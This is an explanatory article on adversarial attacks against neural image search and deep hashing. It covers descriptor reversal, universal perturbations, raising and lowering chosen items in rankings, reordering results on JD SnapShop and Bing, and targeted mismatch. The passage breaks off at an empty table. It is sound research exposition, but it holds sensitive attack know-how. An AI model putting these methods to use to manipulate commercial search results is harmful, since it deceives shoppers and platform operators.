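# Adversarial attacks on content-based image retrieval and deep hashing

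## How image search engines compare pictures, and where an attacker can interfere

Content-based image retrieval finds the pictures in a stored collection that are most similar to a given picture. It compares the images themselves rather than captions or tags. Google Images and Bing Visual Search offer it to the public, shops use it to suggest similar products, and rights holders use it to find copies of their work. The picture a user submits is called the query image, and the stored pictures are called the gallery or database.

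Modern engines use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and treat two pictures as similar when their numbers are close together. This exposes them to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately computed changes that a person barely notices but that greatly change the network's output. Researchers first found such images while studying classifiers, the networks that label pictures, and began making them for search engines around 2018.

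### From a picture to a ranked list

Suppose someone submits a photo of a church tower to an image search engine. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) divide the usual engine's processing into stages in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*. The engine first resizes the photo so that its longer side has a fixed length, such as 1,024 pixels. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, then produces a coarse grid of positions with d filter responses at each one.

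Global pooling reduces each filter's responses across the grid to a single number, so a photo of any shape yields d numbers, one for each of the d filters. That number can be the maximum response (MAC pooling), the sum (SPoC) or a generalised mean (GeM), which raises the responses to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. GeM is the ordinary average when p = 1 and comes close to the maximum when p is large. All three methods ignore position, so a tower on the left and a tower on the right give much the same result. Many different images, most of which look nothing like a tower, can also share the same d numbers.

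The engine then normalises the vector, dividing it by its length so that every picture lies at distance 1 from the origin. The result is the descriptor, or embedding. Some engines also whiten the descriptors, centring them on their mean and rescaling them so that a few strongly correlated directions do not dominate, and then normalise again. Finally, the engine takes the inner product of the query's descriptor with each gallery descriptor and sorts the gallery by these values. For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the inner product, so the picture with the largest inner product is the nearest neighbour.

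An attacker who has a copy of the network can trace the effect of every pixel through these stages and compute which way to change it. However, the first stage, resizing, can weaken the attack. Tolias and colleagues noticed that two implementations of the same down-sampling method gave different descriptors for one attacked image, because perturbations tend to sit in the finest detail. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, measured the effect of resizing on Oxford5k, a benchmark of 5,063 photographs built around 11 Oxford buildings. At full size, their perturbation cut the engine's retrieval score from 78 to 4 out of 100. When they halved the attacked queries before searching, the score was 56, compared with 65 for clean queries halved in the same way.

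What puts two photos of one tower close together is training, in a family of methods called metric learning. The triplet loss is the classic example. It takes a reference picture a, a picture p that ought to be near it and a picture n that ought to be farther away, and charges

loss = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + λ),

where D is the squared distance between descriptors and λ is a margin. With λ = 0.05, D(a, p) = 0.30 and D(a, n) = 0.32, the loss is 0.03, and training pulls p in and pushes n out. Once n has reached 0.35 the loss is zero and the triplet no longer matters. The formula contains no category names, only which picture should be nearer, and that is why these networks can rank pictures of things they never met in training. On CUB-200, a standard benchmark of bird photographs, researchers train on 100 classes and test on the other 100.

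### Binary codes

A descriptor of 2,048 numbers at four bytes each takes up 8 kilobytes, so a billion pictures need about 8 terabytes. Deep hashing replaces the descriptor with a short string of bits, and a 64-bit code takes up only 8 bytes. In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020), Bai, Chen and colleagues define the hash code of a picture x as h = sign(f(x)), where f is a network with K outputs and sign turns each output into +1 or −1. To build f, they take an ordinary classifier and replace its last layer with a hashing layer of 16 to 64 outputs.

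The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient there is zero and gradient descent can't train the network through it. During training the network therefore uses tanh, a smooth curve that runs from −1 to +1, and the engine switches back to sign for searching.

The engine compares codes by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. For example, if K = 4, h = (+1, −1, +1, +1) and h' = (+1, +1, +1, −1), the codes differ in the second and fourth positions, so the distance is 2. The inner product h·h' is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and (K − h·h')/2 = (4 − 0)/2 also gives 2. This formula works for any pair of codes because each agreement adds 1 to the inner product and each difference subtracts 1, so h·h' is K minus twice the number of differences. Flipping the last bit of h' raises the inner product to 2 and lowers the distance to 1.

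The identity helps an attacker because a count of mismatched bits is not differentiable, but the inner product becomes a smooth function of the pixels when tanh outputs replace one of the codes. Bai and colleagues attack this smooth function. Hash codes are also coarse. K bits allow only K + 1 different distances, so many pictures in a large gallery are tied, and flipping a single bit may move a query past thousands of them at once.

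### Why a ranked list is an awkward target

An attack on a classifier aims to push the picture across the boundary of its class. Liu and colleagues point out that retrieval has no such boundary. Users may submit any picture and the gallery may hold any picture, so there is no obvious direction to push in to cause an error. They therefore moved the descriptor as far as possible from where it started, which needs no labels.

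The engine's output is also less useful to an attacker than a classifier's. A classifier returns a label, often with a confidence score, while a search engine returns only an ordered list of pictures. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is a problem for an attacker who can only submit images and look at the results. If the attacker checks only whether all the original top results have gone, the answer stays "no" over a wide range of changes to the image and then jumps to "yes". Until that jump, the attacker can't tell which changes are helping.

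Rank also depends on everything else in the gallery. If an attacker shifts a query's descriptor a fixed distance away from one photo of the tower, that photo still comes first when nothing else lies nearby, but it may drop off the first page when there are thousands of similar towers. Removing every picture of a kind from the results is harder when the gallery contains many of them, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation of their attack. They counted an attack as successful when none of the original top 16 results remained. The success rate was 69% on CUB-200, which has about 59 photos per class, and 90% on online product photos, with about five per product. The two collections differ in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive.

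### What the attacker changes, wants and knows

Some attackers alter the query image. In an example from Li and colleagues, a rights holder might check each submitted design against a database of protected ones, and a copyist perturbs the submission so that the search does not return the original. Others alter a gallery image to influence other people's later searches. This is harder because they must act before the engine indexes the image and can only guess at the queries. An attacker may also alter gallery images in self-defence. Liu and colleagues describe "cybercasing", in which criminals search online photos for people who own valuables and are away on holiday. Someone could perturb their holiday pictures before posting them to avoid being found this way.

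An untargeted attack only has to make the search results wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce results the attacker chose. For example, Bai and colleagues imagine a child who searches with a doctored cartoon and gets violent pictures. Targeted attacks can also protect privacy. Tolias and colleagues alter a picture of a flower so that it returns the results a private photo would. The photo's owner can then check whether the photo is in circulation without giving it to the search company. According to Google's help page in 2019, the company might store uploaded search pictures for seven days.

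The attacker's knowledge of the engine matters most in practice. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. In the black-box case, the attacker lacks the weights and has two options. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on the attacker's own surrogate model and uses it unchanged on the real engine. The other option is to send requests to the engine and learn from the lists it returns, with effort measured by the number of requests. Many cases fall between white-box and black-box. Tolias and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows the convolutional layers, may not know the pooling or the working resolution, and never knows the whitening step.

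The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.032 and Li and colleagues at 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, those are about 8 and 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Tolias and colleagues set no cap but penalize the whole perturbation by λ times its squared size, so their results can't be compared with the others at any single ε.

The usual way to spend a fixed budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from the original picture and chooses a loss, for example the distance between the current descriptor and that of a target picture. Each round has two parts:

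1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel and move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid range.

With a budget of 8 and steps of 3, a pixel that starts at 100 goes to 103, 106 and 109, and is then brought back to 108, the highest value the budget allows. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Bai and colleagues run 2,000 iterations per picture. Saving the finished picture rounds its pixels to whole numbers, which can erase a very faint perturbation. Liu and colleagues at first multiplied their perturbation by ten so that it would survive rounding, but this left visible marks. They later enlarged it only as much as rounding required.

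### Scoring a ranked list

Take a query image of a cat and a gallery of two cats and three dogs, and let the attacker want dogs.

| | Ranked results | Average precision, "cat" | Average precision, "dog" | Relevant image at rank 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean query | cat, dog, cat, dog, dog | 0.83 | 0.53 | yes |
| Attacked query | dog, dog, cat, dog, cat | 0.37 | 0.92 | no |

Average precision is calculated by finding, at each rank that holds a relevant picture, the share of results up to that rank that are relevant, and then averaging those shares. For the clean query, the cats are at ranks 1 and 3, where the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all queries, and an untargeted attacker tries to lower it. t-MAP is the same calculation with the attacker's target label, here "dog", in place of the true one,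 and a targeted attacker tries to raise it. Recall@K is the share of queries with at least one relevant picture among the first K results. The attacked query's first relevant picture is at rank 3, so it counts as a success at K = 3 but not at K = 1 or K = 2.

The clean query already scores 0.53 for "dog" because dogs fill most of the gallery. Untouched queries can also score high on real benchmarks. With 48-bit codes, Bai and colleagues measured a t-MAP of 1.6% for untouched queries on ImageNet but 38% on NUS-WIDE, where pictures often carry several labels. Reaching a t-MAP of 80% is therefore a much bigger achievement on ImageNet than on NUS-WIDE. A high Recall@K is easier to reach as K grows. One attack by Li and colleagues on the bird photographs lowered Recall@1 from 0.61 to 0.16 but Recall@32 only from 0.99 to 0.76.

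### Attacks before deep learning

Engines used to rely on local features, above all SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). SIFT subtracts two differently blurred copies of the image and picks out keypoints, small spots that stand out from their surroundings in the result. It gives each keypoint an orientation based on the brightness gradients around it, then describes the neighbourhood with a 4 × 4 array of histograms. Each histogram covers eight directions, so the description has 128 numbers. One photo yields about a thousand keypoints. The engine looks up each description separately, and the gallery picture with the most matches ranks first.

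Content-based image search engines could match pictures well even after cropping, rotation or compression, and companies used them to catch pirated copies. In 2010, Thanh-Toan Do, Ewa Kijak, Teddy Furon and Laurent Amsaleg argued in *Challenging the Security of Content Based Image Retrieval Systems* that this robustness did not prove the engines secure, because a pirate could study an engine and target its weak points. They thought it was too early to judge whether the engines were secure.

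In 2009, Hsu, Lu and Pei proposed hiding a picture by adding a small patch at each keypoint to flatten the peak that SIFT detects. Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, rebuilt this attack and ran it against an index of 100,000 Flickr pictures with over 103 million descriptions. In their first test, they attacked 1,000 of the pictures at seven strengths, and the engine found the original every time. The attack failed because flattening one peak tends to raise another beside it. At the highest strength, it deleted 871 of an average picture's 1,034 keypoints but created 605 new ones, most of them so close to the old ones that their descriptions still matched.

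The group then used this side effect deliberately. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* (2010) removes keypoints and forges new ones at the same time, which did conceal pictures in a collection of 100,000. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* (2012) leaves the keypoints in place and changes their orientation, which scrambles the 128 numbers. Doërr explains the method in *Content Fingerprinting and Security*, a set of slides from the company Technicolor. A classifier learns the boundary between patches of two orientations, and the attacker pushes each patch across it. A turn of 90 degrees does the most damage. The last paper in the series, *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications* (2012), inserts one picture into another, which defeats engines that also check whether matching keypoints form a consistent geometric pattern. According to Doërr, the insert is small,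 dense with keypoints, and pulls the results towards an item the attacker chooses, which makes this an early targeted attack.

Liu and colleagues later tried several of these methods on a SIFT engine that had to find other photos of the same building, a looser task than spotting a copy. On Oxford5k, removing keypoints with minimal distortion didn't lower mAP, which went from 52.6 to 53.8. The best combination, local smoothing plus forged keypoints, lowered it to 41.2. Their own gradient attack on a neural engine cut mAP from 78.4 to 3.9. The neural attack had some advantage because it distorted the pictures more. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.74 and the SIFT ones 0.92. But a gentler version, at 0.80, still cut mAP to 23. The neural engine is probably easier to attack because it relies on a single vector that responds smoothly to every pixel, while a SIFT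 engine pools hundreds of separate votes that an attacker has to disrupt one at a time.

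## Disrupting a result list and moving chosen images within it

The weakest attacks on a search engine only spoil its results. Stronger ones move particular items up or down the list, or even set the order of the top few. Researchers have built all three kinds against engines that compare real-valued descriptors, mostly assuming that the attacker has a copy of the network.

### Pushing a descriptor away from itself

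Many retrieval networks start out as classifiers. The engine's builders train a network to identify the people or birds in its training pictures, then remove the last layer and use the 2,048 numbers that fed into it as the descriptor. An attacker could put that layer back and run an ordinary classifier attack, hoping that it also changes the descriptor.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) explained in *Open Set Adversarial Examples* why pushing a query image away from the classifier's best guess wastes effort. The query usually shows a person or bird from outside the training classes, so the guess describes it badly, and moving away from that guess shifts the image's descriptor in a poorly chosen direction.

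Their opposite-direction feature attack works on the descriptor itself. Let u be the normalised descriptor of the original query and u′ that of the altered one. The attack minimises

loss = ‖u′ + u‖²,

which is 4 at the start, when u′ = u, and reaches zero when u′ = −u, pointing exactly the opposite way. A true match that had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original query would then have −0.8 and drop to the far end of the list. The attacker needs neither labels nor any knowledge of the gallery.

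Liu and colleagues instead maximise ‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖², the squared distance between the descriptors of the altered and original pictures, with a cap on the perturbation v. For unit-length descriptors this is the same goal. Since ‖u′ + u‖² = 2 + 2u·u′ and ‖u′ − u‖² = 2 − 2u·u′ always add up to 4, lowering one raises the other by the same amount. The methods start differently. The distance and its gradient are both zero at the original picture, so Liu and colleagues start from random noise. The gradient Zheng and colleagues give treats the descriptor's length as constant, so their first step points directly opposite the original descriptor.

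Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on CUB-200 and on Market-1501, a set of 32,668 pictures of 1,501 pedestrians taken by six cameras on a university campus. They trained on 751 of the pedestrians and searched for the other 750. The table gives Recall@1 in percent, with the budget ε in brightness levels out of 255. The "classifier attack" rows show the best result from three standard methods at each budget.

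| | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, opposite-direction | 88.6 | 82.5 | 53.6 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians, classifier attack | 88.6 | 81.1 | 61.2 | 28.1 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Birds, opposite-direction | 44.5 | 39.3 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Birds, classifier attack | 44.5 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 8.7 |

The classifier attacks do slightly better at the smallest budget. The opposite-direction attack becomes clearly better at a budget of 4 levels on pedestrians and 8 on birds. It is also better at removing every correct match from the top ten results. On pedestrians at ε = 16, it cut Recall@10 from 97% to 2.9%, while the best classifier attack cut it to 14%.

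On Cifar-10, an ordinary ten-class classification task, the opposite-direction attack had a less clear advantage. With ε = 2, it left 57% of pictures correctly labelled, while the best classifier attack left only 15.5%. At larger ε, the opposite-direction attack was by far the best at pushing the true class out of the top five, because reversing the descriptor roughly reverses the class scores and moves the first class to last place.

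The altered pedestrian queries also worked on a second network with a different design, cutting its Recall@1 from 90% to 10% at ε = 16. Zheng and colleagues also directly attacked a stronger pedestrian model, which describes horizontal strips of the body separately. It held up better, possibly because an attacker has to turn several strip descriptors at once. Their attack lowered its Recall@1 from 92.7% to 34.0%, and the simplest classifier attack lowered it to 37.1%.

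Liu and colleagues attacked a landmark retrieval engine that used a 101-layer network with GeM pooling, fine-tuned on 120,000 Flickr photos that excluded Oxford and Paris. They altered the 55 standard queries of Oxford5k and the 55 of Paris6k, a similar set of 6,412 pictures. The fall in mAP from 78 to 4 on Oxford5k therefore involved buildings that the network had not trained on. The attack took 500 rounds of optimisation per picture, against 20 for Zheng and colleagues at their largest budget. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) instead trains a generative adversarial network to produce the altered queries, again without labels. Those queries also worked against models other than the one they were made for.

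### One perturbation for every image

Instead of computing a perturbation for each picture, an attacker can compute one in advance and add it to every picture. Such universal perturbations already existed for classifiers. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind QAIR, built one for search engines in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* by inverting the training loss.

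To reverse the triplet loss, Li and colleagues sort a set of pictures into clusters. For each picture they take one neighbour from its own cluster and one picture from the farthest cluster, and minimise

loss = max(0, α + D(far, altered) − D(near, altered)),

where α is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the altered picture is closer to the far picture than to its own neighbour, by at least α. Summing over many pictures while changing only the shared perturbation gives a pattern that scrambles neighbourhoods in general.

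A triplet compares only two pictures at a time, so Li and colleagues also made a version that attacks the whole list. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score in which each item's credit for relevance is divided by log₂(rank + 1). An item keeps all its credit at rank 1, half at rank 3 and a quarter at rank 15, so the top of the list matters most. They order the clusters by distance from the picture, then treat the reverse of that order as the ideal ranking. NDCG has no useful gradient because ranks change in jumps, so they approximate one from pairs of pictures. Each pair is weighted by how much NDCG would change if the two swapped places, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far each lies from the query.

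The perturbations were trained on 1,691 landmark photos and tested on Oxford5k, Paris6k and revised versions of both. The six target engines each combined one of three networks with MAC or GeM pooling. For the strongest engine, a 101-layer network with GeM, mAP on Oxford5k fell from 86.2 to 34.8 with the reversed triplets and to 31.7 with the list version. A universal perturbation designed to fool a classifier lowered it only to 68.5. Averaged over all test sets and measures, the list version removed 48% to 68% of each engine's score.

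Picture size was an obstacle because retrieval engines accept many sizes, and a fixed perturbation has to be resized to fit each one. Li and colleagues therefore resized the picture and the perturbation at random during training. When they trained at a single size of 1,024 pixels, the perturbation cut one engine's score by 25%. When they trained across sizes from 256 to 1,024 pixels, it cut the score by 57%.

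The perturbations are universal across pictures but much less so across networks. A perturbation made for one network with MAC pooling worked nearly as well on the same network with GeM pooling, and vice versa. On a different network, it lowered the score by only 8% to 24%. Zheng and colleagues got far better transfer with perturbations made for individual pictures, but they tested transfer between two pedestrian models trained on the same people, so the results are only loosely comparable.

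Li and colleagues also tested the attack on Google Images with 100 pictures from the Oxford and Paris sets. On average, 63% of the results for a clean picture were missing from the results for its altered version, and Google's suggested keyword for one picture changed from "monochrome" to "tree". The percentage counts every displaced result, even if one photo of a church replaced another photo of the same church. The perturbation therefore affected a commercial engine, but the percentage can't be compared with the drops in mAP.

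### Raising and lowering chosen items

A seller on a shopping site would gain more from moving his own product toward the top of the results and a rival's toward the bottom than from making the results random. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) proposed four attacks for this. The candidate attack alters a gallery image to raise (CA+) or lower (CA−) its rank for a chosen set of queries. A seller can do this with his own listing. The query attack alters the query image to raise (QA+) or lower (QA−) the ranks of chosen gallery images. This requires intercepting the shopper's picture, as a dishonest advertising company might.

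A rank is a whole number and has no gradient, so Zhou and colleagues restate each goal as inequalities between distances. Gallery image c comes first for query q if

d(q, c) < d(q, x) for every other gallery image x.

Each inequality becomes a term that is zero when it holds and positive when it fails. For CA+, the attacker minimises the total over all chosen queries q and gallery images x:

loss = Σ max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x)).

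Suppose the seller's picture is at distance 0.9 from a query and three rivals are at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1. The terms are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, for a loss of 1.0, and the picture ranks third. If the attacker perturbs it until its distance is 0.45, the terms are 0.15, 0 and 0, and it ranks second. PGD lowers the total over a fixed number of iterations. CA− reverses the sign inside each term. The query attacks use the same terms but alter q and sum over the chosen gallery images.

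Altering the query changes its distance to every gallery image, so a shopper who submits a photo of a lamp might notice shelves and toasters in the results alongside the promoted item. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second term to the query attack. This term is a QA+ loss, multiplied by a weight ξ, for the five gallery images that ranked highest for the clean query, excluding the attacker's chosen ones. The attack then promotes the original results together with the target.

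Rank is given as a percentage of the gallery, with 0 at the top and 100 at the bottom. Targets for the raising attacks were picked at random, so their starting rank averages about 50. Targets for the lowering attacks came from the top 1%. The next table gives the average results on Stanford Online Products, a set of 120,000 eBay photos of 23,000 products, with a budget of only 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

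| Attack | Picture altered | Rank before | After, one query or target | After, ten queries or targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ (raise) | gallery image | 50 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| CA− (lower) | gallery image | 1.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| QA+ (raise) | query | 50 | 4.8 | 25.8 |
| QA− (lower) | query | 0.5 | 54.9 | 21.9 |

A change hardly anyone would see can thus move a gallery image from the middle of the list almost to the top, or from the top to the bottom. The percentages make the raising attacks look slightly more effective than they are. The test gallery holds about 60,000 pictures, so a rank that rounds to 0.0% could still be 30th, and 4.8% is around 2,900th, far beyond any page a shopper would look at.

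Raising an item's rank for ten random queries is harder than for one because the queries lie in different directions. This problem doesn't arise with CA− because its ten queries all lie near the target, so one move takes the target away from all of them.

The query attacks look weaker mainly because of the added term, which makes them harder to notice but limits how far they can move the target. Zhou and colleagues varied the term's weight, ξ, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. Without the term, QA+ raised a random target to 0.2%, closer to the top than CA+ did, but the five original results fell to 34%. With ξ = 1, the target reached 6.3% and the original results stayed within 3.6%. With ξ = 10,000, the original results barely moved, and the target moved only from 50% to 38%.

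The attacks were much weaker on simple pictures. With a budget of 0.01, CA+ raised a random target only to 45% on MNIST and to 37% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models trained on harder datasets are more vulnerable, and that real shopping engines may be easier to attack than their test models. But their experiments don't separate the difficulty of a dataset from the size of its images, which may also matter because a colour photo gives the attacker far more values to change than a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels.

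On MNIST, the attacks still worked, though less well, when the attacker had no access to the target network or used a single perturbation for every image. CA+ computed on a small network and used on a larger one moved a random target up the ranking from 50% to 31%, compared with 2% on the small network itself. A universal perturbation raised digits it had not been computed for to 18.5%. Zhou and colleagues also published a defence based on adversarial training. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) replaces it with a stronger one and extends the tests to photographs of birds and cars.

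### Rearranging the top of the list

Moving a product from the middle of a list to the top may look suspicious. Swapping the second and fifth results is harder to notice and may still be worth money, since shoppers click more on higher-ranked results. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack for this purpose. The attacker picks k items, usually the top k for the clean query, chooses an order for them, and alters the query to produce that order.

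If the attacker wants the order A, E, D, C, B, then A must be closer to the query than E, E closer than D, and so on. Zhou and colleagues split this chain of inequalities into all its pairs (10 for five items, 300 for 25) and penalise each pair in the wrong order, as in the candidate attack. They again add a weighted term to keep the chosen items near the top.

Some orders are impossible. Suppose three items lie on a straight line in descriptor space, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker wants the order first, third, second. The query must lie below 1 to be closer to the first item than to the third, and above 1.5 to be closer to the third than to the second. No point meets both conditions, so the attack puts as many pairs in the right order as it can. Zhou and colleagues score it with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by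 the total number of pairs. A clean query scores 0 on average against a random target order, because on average half the pairs are in the right order.

Here too, the attack orders the chosen items less accurately when it must also keep the rest of the list intact. On the product photos, with a budget of 4 levels and no restraining term, the attack reached τ = 0.93, or 97% of pairs in the right order, but the five items ended up at position 974 on average, where nobody would see them. A strong restraining term kept them at an average position of about 5, but τ fell to 0.45, or 72% of pairs. Longer lists were harder to reorder. With 25 items and a budget of 16 levels, the attack got 60% of pairs right.

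Zhou and colleagues then attacked JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese shopping site, which returns the 50 most similar products. They could not compute the loss without the network's weights, so they scored each returned list by whether pairs of the chosen products were in the intended order, counting a pair as wrong if either product had dropped out of the top 50. An optimiser used these scores to choose the next changes to the query. In their main example, a search for traditional Chinese clothing, they rearranged the top five results from A, B, C, D, E to A, E, D, C, B. This took 200 requests and 170 seconds, and changed the query image by one brightness level. The engine's similarity scores for B to E ran from 0.634 down to 0.570 before the attack and from 0.572 up to 0.590 after it, so small shifts were enough to reverse the order.

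The average results were weaker. The site allowed 500 requests a day per user, and for a larger test Zhou and colleagues used at most 100 per picture. With ten items on JD, τ averaged 0.19, which means 59% of pairs were in the right order. With 25 items it averaged 0.04, hardly better than chance. On Bing Visual Search they needed a larger perturbation budget of 8 levels and got 73% of pairs right with five items, 58% with ten and 50% with 25. Some queries failed completely. In a search for a machine learning textbook, JD gave results 22 to 50 the same score, so the attack could not reorder them. Disrupting the results is an easier goal, and the QAIR attack by Li and colleagues did so on Bing with an average of 33 requests.

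A larger budget made the JD attack less effective. At 2 levels, nearly all of the five chosen images stayed in the top 50. At 4 levels, usually one to three did, and at 16, almost none. Evidently, so many images lie close to a query that a modest shift replaces most of its nearest neighbours.

### Why small changes are enough

Part of the explanation is geometric and doesn't depend on neural networks. If items are evenly spread in a plane, doubling the radius of a circle around a query multiplies its area, and so the number of items inside, by 4. In three dimensions the factor is 8, and in ℓ dimensions it is 2 to the power ℓ. When ℓ is large, nearly all of a query's neighbours lie at almost the same distance from it, so a small step moves an item past many of them.

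The relevant ℓ is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from the query. It can be much smaller than the length of the descriptor. For example, if all the images near a query lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet, ℓ is about 2 even when the descriptor has 2,048 numbers.

*The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studied classifiers that copy the label of the nearest stored example. It proved that the expected amount of noise needed to turn a point's k-th nearest neighbour into its nearest shrinks as the intrinsic dimensionality ℓ grows. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), by the same group, extended this result to retrieval. It covers moving a point towards or away from a target, and changes in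 either point's list of neighbours.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a gallery item is at rank k and distance x from the query, and the attacker wants it at rank j, where the present occupant is at distance t. The shortest way is straight towards the query, and the item has to cover a fraction 1 − t/x of its distance. If the number of items within radius r grows like r to the power ℓ, then j/k ≈ (t/x)^ℓ, so

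fraction needed ≈ 1 − (j/k)^(1/ℓ).

To go from rank 100 to rank 1, an item must cover 90% of the distance when ℓ = 2, 37% when ℓ = 10 and 14% when ℓ = 30. The starting rank matters much less than ℓ. With ℓ = 30, an item at rank 10,000 must cover 26% of the distance, less than twice as much as one at rank 100.

In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood*, Furon (2020) assumes for the proof that the distances from the query to the gallery items are independent draws from one distribution, and that this distribution follows a power law with exponent ℓ close to zero distance. Under these assumptions, the formula holds in the limit of a very large gallery with the two ranks held fixed.

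Furon, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also corrected its claim that any perturbation larger than the formula's value is sure to succeed. He derived the full probability distribution of the fraction needed and found that success is not guaranteed. Under his distribution, an attacker moving an image from rank 100 to rank 1 who covers exactly the formula's fraction has a 37% chance of success, whatever ℓ is. With ℓ = 30, covering 20% of the distance instead of 14% raises the chance to about 88%.

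Furon's distribution fitted measurements on six large datasets, four with a billion items each. The 2,048-number network descriptors of ImageNet and Cifar images often had ℓ above 30. For a billion 96-number descriptors of web images, ℓ was often below 5, so large galleries do not always have crowded neighbourhoods. In the web datasets, the distribution did not fit the top rank. He suggests this is probably because some queries have near-copies in the gallery, which lie much closer than everything else and break the assumption of a single distribution. An attacker then has to cover more distance than the formula predicts to reach first place, and hiding an image from a copy-detection engine is probably harder for the same reason.

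The argument gives the distance a descriptor has to move, but the attacker can only change pixels. Furon points out that there may be no picture with the descriptor the attacker wants. If a network's descriptor moves by at most C for each unit of change in the pixels, the attacker needs a pixel change of at least the required distance divided by C. The proof doesn't show that a change of that size is enough.

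The measured attacks also go beyond what the theory covers. The limit applies to items near the top of the list, whereas CA+ moved items from the middle of a gallery of 60,000 with a perturbation of only 2.5 brightness levels. The opposite-direction attack tries to reverse a descriptor, which requires moving it much farther than reordering its neighbours does. Networks must therefore also be very sensitive to small pixel changes. Intrinsic dimensionality does not explain this sensitivity, why one fixed pattern can move thousands of different images, or why a perturbation made for one network sometimes works on another.

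## Making one image return another image's results

An attacker can also alter an image so that searching with it returns another image's whole result list. Tolias and colleagues call this a targeted mismatch attack. They start from a carrier image, such as a flower, and alter it until its descriptor matches that of a hidden target, such as a photo of a tower. The altered image still looks like a flower to a person, but a search with it returns pictures of the tower.

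The attack was meant to let people search with a private or copyrighted photo without uploading it. It hides the photo but not its subject, because the search company can still see what the results have in common, for example that they all show the same tower.

A malicious user could alter gallery images in this way so that they appear in other people's search results. Tolias and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it as an open problem.

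### Three ways to match the target

The attack minimises

L(x) = ℓ(x, x_t) + λ‖x − x_c‖²,

where x is the altered picture, x_t the target and x_c the carrier. The first term, the performance loss, measures how much the network's outputs for x and x_t differ. The second measures how far x has moved from the carrier, and the weight λ sets how much that matters. The attacker starts at x = x_c, follows the gradient of L, and clips the pixels to their valid range after every step.

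Tolias and colleagues tried three versions of the performance loss. The simplest compares the global descriptors, written h(x):

ℓ = 1 − h(x)·h(x_t).

This is zero when the two unit-length descriptors are identical. To compute it, the attacker must know the engine's convolutional layers, pooling method and working resolution.

A stricter version compares the activation tensor g(x), the full grid of filter responses before pooling:

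ℓ = ‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖² / N,

where N is the number of responses in the grid. If the two grids are identical, then so is everything an engine computes from them. The attacker doesn't need to know the pooling method, and the attack should also work on engines that extract local features from the grid.

The third version compares histograms. For each of the d filters, it counts how many positions gave weak, medium or strong responses and ignores where those positions are:

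ℓ = (1/d) Σ ‖u_i(x) − u_i(x_t)‖,

where u_i is the histogram of filter i. An ordinary histogram changes in jumps, which gives no useful gradient, so each response counts partly towards several neighbouring bins. Matching histograms guarantee matching descriptors under any global pooling method that ignores position.

Suppose one filter responds to the tower with 0, 0, 1 and 3 at four positions, so its maximum is 3 and its sum is 4. A flower with responses 3, 3, 3 and 3 has the same maximum as the tower but a different sum, so for this filter it matches under MAC pooling but not under SPoC. Responses of 3, 1, 0 and 0 have the same histogram as the tower's, and therefore the same maximum, sum and generalised mean. They still don't match under the tensor version, which requires 0, 0, 1 and 3 in that order.

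The tensor version hides a photo poorly because it matches the order. The grid records where in the picture each filter responded, so copying it tends to copy the tower's outline onto the flower. Raising λ suppresses the visible traces, but the activations still reveal the target. When Tolias and colleagues used an existing method to reconstruct pictures from the activations of their altered flowers, the target appeared in the tensor version's reconstruction but not in the other two. A search company has the network it needs to try this reconstruction. The tensor version also took 1,000 iterations, compared with 100 for each of the other two, and distorted the carrier more.

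Tolias and colleagues tested the attack on four benchmarks, using all 70 queries from each of ROxford and RParis, the revised versions of Oxford5k and Paris6k, and the first 50 from each of Holidays and Copydays. Each query photo was a target, and the carrier was usually the same flower image. They compared the mAP when searching with the altered carrier to the mAP when searching with the original query photo. The next table gives the results on RParis for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, at the original resolution. R-MAC takes maxima within regions of the grid and CroW weights the positions before summing, so both depend on position.

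| Engine's pooling | GeM | MAC | SPoC | R-MAC | CroW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
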